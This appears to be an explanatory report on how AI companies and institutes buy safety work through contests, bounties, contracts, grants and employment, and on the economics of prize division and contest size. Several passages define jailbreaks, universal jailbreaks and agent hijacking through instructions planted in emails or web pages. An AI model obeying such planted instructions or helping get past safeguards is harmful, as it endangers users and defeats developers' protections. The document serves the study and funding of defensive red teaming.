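# Contests and bounties as ways to buy AI safety work

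## What contests, bounties, contracts and salaries pay for

AI safety work is the research, testing and engineering done to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some people who do it earn salaries, and others work under contracts or on grants. AI companies, government institutes and charities also buy some of this work by offering money for results. They announce a problem, let people attempt it at their own expense, and pay those who succeed. The offer may be a contest, with a prize fund and usually a closing date, or a bounty, which stays open and pays for one finding after another. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, relaunched its arena with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will pay up to $172,000 for a single exceptional report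 of a critical flaw, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

The buyer is the party that wants the work and provides the money for it. A contestant is anyone who works for a prize or bounty with no guarantee of pay.

### Six ways to buy one test

A company about to release a chat model may have trained it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and added filters that block dangerous answers. Before the release, the company wants to know whether an outsider can get past these safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets past them and makes the model give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, which is more serious because an attacker doesn't have to start again with each question. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to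 find such weaknesses. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes it as deliberately taking up an opponent's point of view.

One working jailbreak proves that the company's safeguards can fail, but a month without one is much weaker evidence that they work, since the attackers may have been few, unskilled or half-hearted. So the company needs both findings and evidence that capable people tried hard. Contests, bounties, contracts and salaries differ in which of these they pay for.

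In a **winner-take-all contest**, the whole prize goes to the best entry or to the first that meets a stated standard. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), despite its name, came close to the second kind. Its top prize was $25,000 for whoever first wrote a single prompt that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The only other fixed prize was $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts, though OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. In a pure race of this sort, the company pays only the running costs if nobody succeeds, and anyone who fails or finishes after the winner is paid nothing. In a contest for the best entry, the company must award the prize even if every entry is poor, unless the rules set a minimum standard.

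In a **multi-prize contest**, the buyer divides the money among several ranked or qualifying entries. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download, in August 2025, it offered $500,000 for reports of previously unnoticed flaws. Contestants could submit up to five issues with a report that others could reproduce, and expert judges were to score the entries on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). Turkmenportal (2025) reported that ten winning teams were to share the fund equally, which comes to $50,000 each. The eleventh team in a contest like this gets no money, even if its report is nearly as good as the tenth team's, and the buyer still has that report to read.

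A **bounty** is a standing offer to pay for each valid finding, usually only to the first person who reports it. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes payment per issue, with no base salary, in its definition. A company running a bounty would publish a list of prices and a scope, which sets out the systems people may attack and the failures that count, and would keep paying as long as valid reports came in. The wording of the scope strongly affects which findings earn a reward. In the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, text that hijacks a user's AI agent (a model that acts for the user in a browser or other software) earns a reward only if the hijack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to separate private campaigns. A bounty also has no built-in limit on the total bill, so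 a company whose safeguards have many flaws keeps paying for each one reported unless it caps the budget or closes the offer.

Under a **contract**, the company picks a supplier and agrees to pay for specified work or time, such as two hundred hours of attacks and a written account of what the attackers tried. The supplier collects the fee whether or not it finds a jailbreak. OpenAI (2023) bought red teaming on roughly these terms when it set up its Red Teaming Network. It chose outside experts to suit each project, paid them for their time, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning instead of attacking its model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked third-party assessors to review the methods and results of its own worst-case tests, because repeating them would have taken so many resources.

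A **grant** is money that a funder pays in advance for proposed research, with no result guaranteed. The researcher usually sets the task. For example, someone might propose a year's study of why filters miss certain kinds of attack, and the company or a charity would fund it knowing that the year could end without an answer. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives this kind of support as credits for using its models. According to *What Is a Challenge Competition?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), an agency awarding grants or contracts chooses among proposals and then pays in steps as the work proceeds, while in a contest it generally judges finished work. AHRQ adds that a contract has a detailed specification while a contest has fewer requirements, which leaves contestants freer to try approaches that the buyer had not thought of.

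The company can also **employ** red-teamers, which lets it direct their daily work, show them confidential details of how it trained the model, and move them to a new problem when the safeguards hold. Rethink Priorities accepts that salaried testers may engage more steadily and know the system better, but warns of a conflict of interest because they are testing their employer's product and sometimes their colleagues' work.

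| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who bears the cost of failure | Who chooses the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all contest | Having the best entry, or the first to meet the standard | Contestants | Contestants volunteer; the buyer may vet them |
| Multi-prize contest | Placing high enough, or qualifying | Contestants who win nothing | Contestants volunteer; the buyer may vet them |
| Bounty | A valid finding that nobody has reported before | Contestants | Contestants volunteer; the buyer may vet them |
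| Contract | Hours worked or agreed work delivered | Mostly the buyer | The buyer |
| Grant | Acceptance of a proposal, sometimes with later instalments | The funder | The funder, from among applicants |
| Employment | Time in the job | The buyer | The buyer |

In the table, failure means work that yields nothing the buyer can use. The buyer bears part of the cost of failure under every scheme, because someone has to read the entries to find out which are useless. A contract can also shift risk back to the supplier if the fee depends on delivery and the job takes twice as long as expected.

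Some contests limit who can enter. OpenAI admitted only vetted applicants to its GPT‑5 biology bounty and required them to maintain secrecy. A buyer who does this chooses who can compete but still does not know in advance whom it will pay.

Prize rules often combine several schemes. In a contest on dangerous reasoning, Gray Swan set aside $7,500 in each of two waves for the twenty contestants who made the models misbehave in the most ways. A further $2,500 per wave went to "first break" bounties, for the first person to make a given model fail on every target behaviour in the wave. HackerOne, a bounty platform, lets customers add small "pay-for-effort" jobs to a bounty programme as proof that someone has examined a particular area. An ordinary bounty doesn't pay for such evidence of serious trying, which is the second of the jailbreak buyer's two needs.

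### Three kinds of safety work

Breaking safeguards is only one kind of work that buyers want. Three kinds of safety work have attracted prize money, and they differ in how easily a buyer can tell a good result from a bad one.

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs and situations that make a system fail. It includes jailbreaking and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will later read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked with Gray Swan on adversarial testing contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that contests are useful because real attackers keep inventing methods and adapting them to the target, so a fixed list of old attacks soon stops being a fair test. Checking a finding is comparatively easy, since the buyer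 can run the attack again. But a model may give different answers to the same input, which is why OpenAI's agent bounty has a success-rate requirement, and someone still has to decide whether the answer was harmful.

Developers and governments use datasets and evaluation tasks, made up of questions, problems and simulated jobs, to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. A benchmark is a set of these with a common scoring method, so that people can compare models. A buyer may pay contestants either to write the questions or to build systems that score well on them. Someone who sells a test question has to persuade the buyer that the answer key is right and that the question measures what it is meant to measure. A flaw in the answer key or the question may surface only after months of use.

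Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It can produce a training method, an experiment, a proof, or an argument that a promising method will fail in more capable systems. Little of this can be scored automatically, and the few experts able to judge it may need days to assess one entry and may still disagree. Funders have nevertheless offered prizes for it. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows).

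### The platforms and their vocabulary

Most buyers use an outside platform to run their contests. Of 367 AI contests held in 2023 that had meaningful prize money or a link to a conference, 317 ran on one, according to Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*. Terms vary between platforms. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens call a contest a "challenge" if a formula scores it and a "competition" if a panel judges it. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them staff of the platform Kaggle, do almost the opposite in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, defining an AI competition by its objective scoring function. Here, "contest" covers both.

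Kaggle, a contest platform owned by Google, has more than 16 million registered users. A buyer posts a problem with some data, and teams upload predictions or code. After each upload, teams see their place on a public leaderboard, which changes during the contest. The leaderboard scores use only part of the test data. Kaggle computes the final scores on a separate, private part, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*.

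A hidden test set is data that the organisers keep from contestants and use to score their final entries. Without it, a team could submit hundreds of slightly different versions and keep whichever happened to suit the visible data. In some contests, Kaggle also runs the teams' code on machines with no network connection, so that the test data stays with Kaggle.

Topcoder sells software work by contest. Experienced members break a client's project into small pieces and run each as a contest, often lasting a few days or less. Code contests pay first and second place, according to Topcoder's *The Challenge Model*, and clients pay for the work they receive instead of the hours spent on it. The site also runs winner-take-all races, which end as soon as one entry passes review, and bug hunts that pay for each verified bug. It offers fixed-term contract jobs too, and usually gives private, one-person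 tasks to people who have already won contests, so winning a contest can also lead to that work.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd host bounties for other organisations. Outside researchers, whom the industry calls hackers even when they have permission, report flaws, and the platform can handle triage, which means checking and sorting the reports to find the valid ones. In programmes that HackerOne manages, its analysts check reports first and pass the valid ones to the customer, as one analyst describes in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*.

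The buyer judges the work before paying for it. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty or Bust! The Art of Triage* advises organisations to pay once they have confirmed a report and assessed its impact. In some programmes the person doing the triage sets the amount immediately, and in others a committee meets each week to agree on it. HackerOne also keeps a reputation score for each hacker. According to its *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds seven points, one that shows no reproducible problem subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten. Without these penalties, a contestant could send in guesses at almost no risk and leave the buyer to sort them.

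A valid finding that someone else has already reported is a duplicate and normally earns no bounty. Deciding whether two findings are the same takes judgement. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* proposes treating the second flaw as a duplicate if fixing the first removes the need to fix it. If each flaw needs its own change to the code, the buyer should pay for both. This test suits ordinary software, where engineers can usually point to the lines they changed. It is harder to apply to a language model, because a round of retraining may block dozens of unrelated jailbreaks, or block one wording of a jailbreak but miss a paraphrase.

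### Effort, quality, duplication and withholding

A buyer's choice of scheme also affects how people behave, most obviously how hard they work. A skilled attacker who learns that forty others are after the same prize may work harder or may decide not to enter, depending partly on the size of the prize and how it is divided. More effort doesn't necessarily mean better work, since a thousand hours of recycled prompts can be worth less to the company than an afternoon from one specialist in the right field.

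Duplication is the effort wasted when several people do work that the buyer needs only once. A manager can give each employee a different part of the system to attack, but contestants choose for themselves, often without knowing what the others are trying, and they usually have reason to start with whatever looks easiest.

Withholding means keeping a finding or partial result secret because revealing it later, or elsewhere, pays better. Suppose a contestant has a prompt that gets answers to seven of the company's ten forbidden questions, but the rules pay only for all ten. Reporting the prompt now might earn nothing and could help a rival finish first, so the contestant has good reason to stay quiet and keep working. Meanwhile, the company does not know that anyone with the same idea could get answers to those seven questions.

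## How the prize is divided, and what that does to effort and risk-taking

Contestants do the work whether or not they win, and most do not win. Harvard Business Review's *4 Mistakes That Kill Crowdsourcing Efforts* (2017) reported that InnoCentive, a platform for scientific contests, had attracted 380,000 people to 2,000 contests over ten years, and that 99.4% of them had never won. Each contestant decides how much work a chance of winning is worth, and the buyer influences that decision by how it divides the prize.

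### How much a prize is worth working for

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. In its simplest form, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of all the effort in the contest, so someone who does a tenth of the work has a one-in-ten chance. Measure effort in dollars, and suppose that the prize is V, that one contestant spends x, and that all the rivals together spend R. The contestant's expected profit is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the cost, which is also the general form in the survey *The theory of contests*:

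V × x/(x + R) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the chance of winning by about R/(x + R)². It is worth spending as long as V × R/(x + R)² is greater than 1, and the contestant stops when the two are equal. If there are n identical contestants, they all stop at the same amount, so R is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these in gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n²

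For a prize of $100,000, this works out as follows.

| Contestants | Each spends | Together they spend | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

As more contestants enter, total spending approaches the value of the prize, but each contestant spends less. If an hour of skilled work costs $100, ten contestants work 90 hours each, while a hundred contestants work just under ten hours each. If finding a universal jailbreak takes one person fifty hours of continuous work, only the smaller group could find it in this model, although a larger group may bring other benefits, such as a wider range of ideas.

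The formula holds for contestants who are identical and risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of $100,000 is worth $1,000. It also requires that they know how many rivals they have, choose their effort once, can afford it, care only about the money and judge their chances correctly. Real contestants break most of these conditions. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) drops the last condition and lets contestants overestimate how much their own effort counts. With two contestants this lowers spending, because each thinks that less work will be enough. With ten contestants who all believe that their effort counts double, the same kind of algebra gives spending of about $14,900 each, or $149,000 in total for a $100,000 prize. A buyer might welcome that once, but contestants who keep losing money are unlikely to keep entering.

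### When one prize gets more work than several

Schweinzer and Segev found that a single prize gets the most total effort in Tullock's model, a result cited in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018). Other models give other answers, mostly because their assumptions about the cost of effort and the role of luck differ.

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) models a contest between people who differ in ability. Each knows their own ability but not their rivals', and effort is easier for those with more ability. There is no luck, so whoever puts in the most effort wins. The buyer has a fixed sum for prizes and wants as much total effort as possible.

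Adding a dollar to the first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able contestants, who are most likely to win it. Moving that dollar to a second prize makes contestants of low or middling ability work harder, because second place is within their reach, but the most able ease off because they lose less by missing first place. Moldovanu and Sela prove that if each extra hour of work is as burdensome as the last (a linear cost) or less so (a concave cost), the effort lost from the most able always outweighs the effort gained from the others. A single prize is then best, however ability is distributed among the contestants.

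If each extra hour of work is harder than the last (a convex cost), several prizes may work better than one. Moldovanu and Sela's joking example is a $20 prize that the economist Avinash Dixit gave to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of a course. Clapping hurts more the longer it goes on, so they recommend several prizes. A contestant who attacks AI models in the evenings after a full-time job probably has convex costs too. Someone who spends a week learning how a model's filters behave, and then finds further attacks quickly, is closer to the concave case.

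The gain from splitting the prize can be small even when costs are convex. Moldovanu and Sela's worked example has three contestants, the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, and the least able contestant possible has twice the costs of the most able. The best split is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. Their formulas imply that this split produces about 4% more total effort than a single prize.

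Drugov and Ryvkin model identical contestants whose results are effort plus a random amount of luck. Everyone works equally hard, so luck alone decides the ranking. Extra work benefits a contestant only if it might move them up a place, which depends on how close the next person is. When luck is light-tailed, as with a bell curve, extreme results are rare and the leaders finish close together. A little more work could change who comes first, so a single first prize gets the most work for the money. When luck is heavy-tailed, a few results are far ahead of the others, and more work by the runner-up would seldom have changed the winner. Prizes for lower places, where contestants finish closer together, then get more work for the same money.

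Which of these cases applies depends on the failure rate, f/(1 − F), where f is the probability density of luck at a given level and 1 − F is the probability of being luckier than that. If the failure rate rises with luck, a single prize gets the most effort. If it falls throughout, as it does for power laws, the buyer should pay everyone the same except the person who comes last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers a case in between, where luck follows Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. It finds that the best proportion of winners is above zero but below half, and rises as the tails get fatter.

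The results of a search for jailbreaks may well have heavy tails, with one contestant finding a method that breaks every model while the others find tricks that work on one question. Contestants who expect this have little reason to work a second week for a single top prize.

However, contestants have some control over their luck. A red-teamer can use a familiar attack that will probably have a modest effect, or try an idea that will probably fail but might break the whole system. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) models contestants who choose their effort and can also take any gamble that leaves their average result unchanged. It finds that a single prize then does at least as well as any other division, whatever the shape of the cost curve.

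Kim and colleagues' explanation starts from an earlier result by Fang, Noe and Strack about equally able contestants with no luck involved. Anyone who always works the same number of hours is easy to beat by working slightly longer, so contestants keep their effort unpredictable. A bigger top prize makes them vary it more, so some work very hard while others barely try. If each extra hour is harder than the last (convex costs), this variation lowers average effort, which is why Fang, Noe and Strack favour equal prizes for everyone but the last in that case. Contestants who can gamble on their approach don't need to vary their hours. They can work steadily and let the risky idea provide the unpredictability, so the argument for sharing the prize no longer applies. But Kim and colleagues also show that, when costs are convex throughout, contestants put in the same effort however the money is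 divided, so a single prize only ties with the alternatives.

These two models disagree because Drugov and Ryvkin impose luck on the contestants, while Kim and colleagues let contestants choose their own risks. A jailbreak contest has both kinds of luck, since contestants pick their methods but not the judge who reads their entry. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds timing by modeling a race in which a contestant who has fallen behind may switch to a long shot. In its model, a single prize is best only when the buyer's budget is small.

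*Optimal Award Scheme in Innovation Tournaments* (Ales, Cho and Körpeoğlu, 2017) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single prize to be best when results depend partly on technical uncertainty or the judges' tastes. The conditions fail when contestants think it very likely that only a few of them will receive high marks, which fits Drugov and Ryvkin's finding about heavy tails. They also fail when contestants can produce a high-quality entry without the cost of each extra unit of effort rising substantially, which is nearly the reverse of what Moldovanu and Sela found. Moldovanu and Sela model uncertainty about rivals' ability, whereas Ales and colleagues model uncertainty about how an entry will turn out and how judges will mark it. Ales and colleagues still conclude that a single prize is best in many practical situations, especially when contestants think a lucky mark is as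 likely as an unlucky one.

Most of these results are about total or average effort, but a safety buyer may want something else. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) solves one model for two aims. A buyer who cares only about the greatest effort by any one person should admit two contestants and offer one prize, while a buyer who cares about total effort should shortlist more people and give equal prizes to all but the last. On risk, Kim and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work by Ke and others in which more unequal prizes spread results more widely. A wide spread suits a company that wants to find the single worst jailbreak, since it can ignore the failures, but is less useful to a company that wants evidence that capable people attacked every part of its safeguards.

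### Experiments and simulations with real contests

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran an experiment in a software contest held with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher in Baja California, Mexico. The 184 people who signed up, 93 alone and 91 in 39 teams, had 54 hours to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. The researchers randomly assigned each team or solo contestant to one of two contests, each with a $15,000 prize fund, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. In one contest, the best entry won the whole fund. In the other, the top four entries won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each.

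About a third of contestants submitted an entry in each contest (33.3% under the single prize and 30.3% under ten), for 42 entries in all. Three judges marked each entry on five criteria without knowing which contest it came from. The single-prize entries did better on novelty, with an average rank score of 3.21 against 2.61 for the ten-prize entries, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). Their overall score was also higher, at 2.74 against 2.43, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.227). There was no significant advantage on any of the other four criteria.

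This is decent evidence that a single prize encourages people to try something new, and novelty was the one criterion on which Graff Zivin and Lyons had predicted a difference. But there were only 42 entries, and they had planned for a sample about twice the size. They are also unsure why the effect occurred. The 2020 working paper reported that the less risk-averse half of contestants produced more novel work under the single prize, while the more cautious half showed no significant change. According to a footnote in the published version, risk-lovers did no better under the single prize than other people did.

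MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests* describes a separate experiment in which people proposed ways to make surveys more engaging. Contestants offered several small prizes spent less time on their ideas than those offered one large prize, and their ideas were less novel, even among the best entries. Splitting the prize drew more ideas from women and older people, whom the researchers expected to be less confident of winning a single prize, but it did not raise participation among others.

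Graff Zivin and Lyons's contestants signed up before they knew how the prizes would be divided, so the experiment could not show whether a single prize discourages people from entering. Kireyev (2020), in *Markets for ideas*, studied this question by building a statistical model of contests for advertising ideas and simulating other ways of dividing the same money. His data covered 181 contests and 8,875 participants, and included browsing records that showed how many people had looked at a contest and decided not to enter, according to his general-audience article for INSEAD Knowledge, *The Secret to Successful Crowdsourcing Contests*. In the simulations, most buyers would have received more and better entries if they had given prizes to 20–30% of the expected entries, with no more than one prize per person. Going from two prizes to three or four made little difference.

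The article applies this to a contest that several technology companies ran on Kaggle for software to detect deepfakes (videos faked with AI). More than 2,000 teams entered, and five of them shared $1 million, with 80% going to the top two. Under Kireyev's rule, there would have been at least 400 winners, with an average prize of $2,500 or less. The rule probably doesn't apply to a contest like this one. An advertising idea may take an afternoon, which a modest chance of a small prize can justify. A good deepfake detector takes weeks of work and a lot of computing, and $2,500 might not cover the cost.

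The best way to divide the prize also depends on whether the buyer wants effort or participation. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) finds that when contests compete for the same people, a buyer who wants effort should offer one prize whatever its rivals do, while a buyer who wants participation should offer equal prizes to the first several finishers. Fewer entrants can also mean less total effort. In the model in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026), with convex costs, rewarding only the best performers makes some people work harder and others drop out, and the dropouts reduce total effort by more than the others increase it.

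Contestants can also drop out between one contest and the next. *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, by Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, describes an online experiment that let the same people enter two idea contests in a row. Half began with a winner-take-all contest, and the other half with one that split the same total among the top twenty. In the first round, the single prize produced significantly better ideas. Then 37% of the winner-take-all group returned for the second contest, against 50% of the multi-prize group, according to the researchers' 2017 article *The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes*. In that second round, the multi-prize contest produced the better ideas. People who had won nothing in the first contest put less effort into the second and had fewer ideas.

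Hofstetter and colleagues attribute this to people taking even a small award as evidence that they are good at the task, which makes them more willing to try again. They found the same pattern in records from a real contest platform. If they are right, a buyer could keep some of the losers entering contests without splitting the prize among more people, because encouraging comments or ratings can have similar effects.

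A company that wants one round of attacks before a release may not care whether the losers come back. An organiser like Gray Swan cares much more, because it runs one contest after another and needs skilled attackers to return for each new model. The effect of sharing the prize also depends on what contestants learn about one another's progress, which Columbia Business School lists as the other main choice for contest designers.

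### Contestants who dislike risk or cannot pay up front

Most of the models above assume risk-neutral contestants. A risk-averse person would rather have a certain $900 than a one-in-a-hundred chance of $100,000, even though the gamble is worth $1,000 on average. Moldovanu and Sela conjectured that several prizes would be best when contestants are risk-averse enough. *Performance-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2017) later showed that when there are many risk-averse contestants, the buyer typically gets the best performance by offering many prizes that get gradually smaller from first place down.

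Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, found that when the prize is small, risk-averse contestants in Tullock's model spend nearly the same proportion of it as risk-neutral ones. Risk aversion is therefore probably not a reason to divide a bounty of a few hundred dollars. It is a stronger reason to divide a six-figure prize that takes months of unpaid work, especially when contestants have rent to pay.

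Some people mind a loss much more than they enjoy an equal gain, which economists call loss aversion. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) looks for prizes that work well when the buyer knows little about contestants' costs. Its answer is to pay everyone the same amount except whoever comes last, who gets nothing or, if loss aversion is strong, a smaller sum. The paper is mainly about contests within organisations, where a manager knows who is competing. In an open contest on the internet, a prize for nearly everyone would attract thousands of worthless entries unless the buyer also set a minimum standard.

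Sharing the prize does much less for contestants who start with no money, because they need it before they do the work and any prize comes afterwards. In Tullock's model, suppose that five of the ten contestants who would each spend $9,000 competing for a $100,000 prize can afford only $2,000. The other five respond by spending about $14,500 each, so total spending falls by only 8%, from $90,000 to about $82,400. But each of the poorer contestants now has a 2.4% chance of winning instead of 10%, however talented they are, and some of them will decide not to enter. If the best attackers happen to be students with little money, most of the work the buyer pays for will come from other people.

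A buyer can deal with this directly by giving contestants free access to models, computing credits or a small grant before they start. It could also pay some of the prize money earlier. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) tests prizes that depend on what happens during a contest as well as on the final ranking, and finds in both a statistical model and a randomised trial that they can significantly improve the results. The paper tests these prizes as an incentive, but if the buyer paid them out as contestants earned them, they would also help people who could not otherwise afford to keep working until the end.

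## How many people compete, and how much work is duplicated

A buyer also has to decide how many people to let in. In Tullock's model, each contestant does less work as more people enter. But a buyer who needs one good answer only needs the best entry to be good, and the best of a hundred attempts is usually better than the best of ten.

### The best of many attempts

The table shows how many standard deviations above the average entry the best one should be, assuming everyone works equally hard and the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread.

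| Entries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 entries to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected quality of the best entry, and the next 900 entries add only another 0.73. If competing against 99 rivals instead of 9 discourages people so much that the average entry gets worse by more than 0.97 standard deviations, the buyer would do better with 10 contestants.

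Extra entries are worth more when results have heavy tails, which may be the case in a search for jailbreaks. If results follow a power law in which a result twice as good is four times as rare, the best of 100 entries is on average about three times as good as the best of 10.

### Arguments for small and large contests

In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) explains that research contests are useful because a buyer often can't see how hard researchers are working and a court can't verify what they have produced, which makes an ordinary contract hard to enforce. A prize fixed in advance avoids both problems. But each researcher in the model does less work as the number of contestants grows, so Taylor concludes that the buyer should limit entry.

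Fullerton and McAfee (1999) find that for a large class of contests, the best number of contestants is two. Two are enough to create rivalry, and each of two equal contestants still has an even chance of winning. The buyer has to pick the right two, so Fullerton and McAfee propose auctioning the places in a way designed to select the best-qualified candidates. A small contest also gives the buyer fewer entries to read.

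The case for open entry comes from Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*. They point out that a sales manager wants good results from the whole team, whereas a research department would happily accept a hundred bad ideas along with one outstanding one. In their model of an open-ended problem, such as designing a new product, contestants are equally able and the quality of an entry is

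a × ln(effort) + luck

Here a measures how much work improves an entry, and the logarithm means that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Luck includes the buyer's taste, which contestants can't predict. Terwiesch and Xu give luck a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. If b measures its spread, the best of n draws is on average b × ln n above the mean. With a fixed prize, each contestant's effort is proportional to (n − 1)/n², as it is in Tullock's model. The expected quality of the best entry is therefore a constant plus

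a × ln((n − 1)/n²) + b × ln n

Going from ten contestants to a hundred lowers the quality of the best entry by 2.21a through lost effort and raises it by 2.30b through extra luck, where a and b measure how much work and luck matter. The larger contest gives a better winner unless work matters more than luck. Even then, Terwiesch and Xu prove that a buyer who cares only about the best entry can leave the contest open, because contestants compete so hard that additional people would expect to lose money and stay away before there are enough of them to make the best entry worse.

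Searching for a jailbreak is closer to what Terwiesch and Xu call a trial-and-error project, in which contestants run experiments and submit their best result. Open entry is again best, but the gain is small. The total number of experiments is proportional to (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of contestants, so a hundred contestants run only 10% more experiments in total than ten do. The model also counts four experiments by one person and six by another as equal to ten by a single person, which overstates their value if both people try the same prompts.

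The argument for open entry depends on what the buyer wants. Terwiesch and Xu find that a buyer who cares about the average quality of all entries should restrict entry in every type of contest they model. A company that wants evidence that capable people tried hard to break its safeguards is closer to this buyer than to one looking for a single brilliant idea.

*Parallel Innovation Contests* (Körpeoğlu, Korpeoglu and Hafalır, 2020) cites later work showing that open entry is best only when the results are uncertain enough. The paper finds a similar rule for letting people enter several contests at once. Organisers seeking novel ideas gain from allowing this, because each contest attracts a wider range of people. For less novel work, such as finding software bugs, organisers may do better by limiting each person to one contest, so that people don't divide their effort.

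### What happened in Topcoder's contests

Topcoder's regular programming contests are an unusually good test of these theories because people attempt the same problems against different numbers of competitors, and that number depends largely on chance. Contestants have 75 minutes to solve three problems, which software then marks. They compete for prizes and rank mainly within virtual rooms of up to 20 people, and the size of a room depends partly on how many people fail to turn up.

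Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared results from 9,661 of these room-level contests on 645 problems. They adjusted for the skill of the people in each room and measured each problem's uncertainty by the number of fields it drew on. A typical single-field problem was to find how many overlapping playing cards are needed to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A basketball strategy problem combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a solution that passed.

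| Problems | Change in average score per added contestant | Change in top score per added contestant |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.63 | −0.88 (not statistically significant) |
| One field | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Several fields | −2.32 | +2.19 |

The average score across the whole sample was about 283 points. Adding five people to a room would therefore lower the average by about 23 points and leave the top score almost unchanged. The top score would fall by 27 points on single-field problems and rise by 11 on problems spanning several fields. This difference is statistically significant and supports the idea that large contests suit uncertain problems. But an 11-point gain is small when problems are typically worth 250, 500 or 1,000 points. Nearly all rooms held 15 to 20 people, so the results are weak evidence about opening a contest to thousands.

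Average scores fell by a similar amount in contests without cash prizes, where people competed for rank and reputation. Crowding may therefore still matter to a buyer when contestants care more about a leaderboard than about money.

Adding competitors affects contestants differently depending on their skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 Topcoder contests that had cash prizes and randomly assigned contestants to rooms. They estimated that when a room grows from 17 contestants to 19, the least skilled score about the same, most others score lower, and the most skilled score higher.

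Moldovanu and Sela's model, described earlier, predicts this pattern. Another rival makes little difference to someone who already had almost no chance of winning. A middling contestant's modest chance shrinks, so they put in less effort. The strongest contestants can often win without full effort, so more rivals give them a reason to work harder. Only about 5% of the observations came from people skilled enough to respond by working harder.

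Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti then used a fitted version of the model to simulate larger changes. Increasing the number of contestants from 14 to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the highest by 386. When prize money grew in proportion to the number of contestants, the average rose by 113 points and the highest by 1,096. These figures are less reliable than the measured ones because 14 and 25 are both outside the range of room sizes in the data. The 386-point rise is also equivalent to about 35 points per added contestant over three problems, whereas the 2011 study found almost no change in the top score on each problem.

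A buyer can accept everyone and still limit the number of rivals each person faces by dividing entrants into rooms, as Topcoder does. Topcoder gives every room the same problems, which is fair when the aim is to rank programmers, but a buyer who wants to find flaws would be paying several rooms to search the same places.

### Counting the duplicates

Suppose that each of n contestants finds flaw k with probability p_k, independently of the others. The chance that everyone misses it is (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected number of distinct flaws found is the sum, over all the flaws, of

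1 − (1 − p_k)^n

If each of n contestants has probability p_k of finding flaw k, the expected number of finds, including duplicates, is n times the sum of the p_k. For example, a system might have ten easy flaws, each of which a contestant has a 50% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, each with a 2% chance.

| Contestants | Valid finds | Distinct flaws found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
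| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 26 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 104 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 520 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

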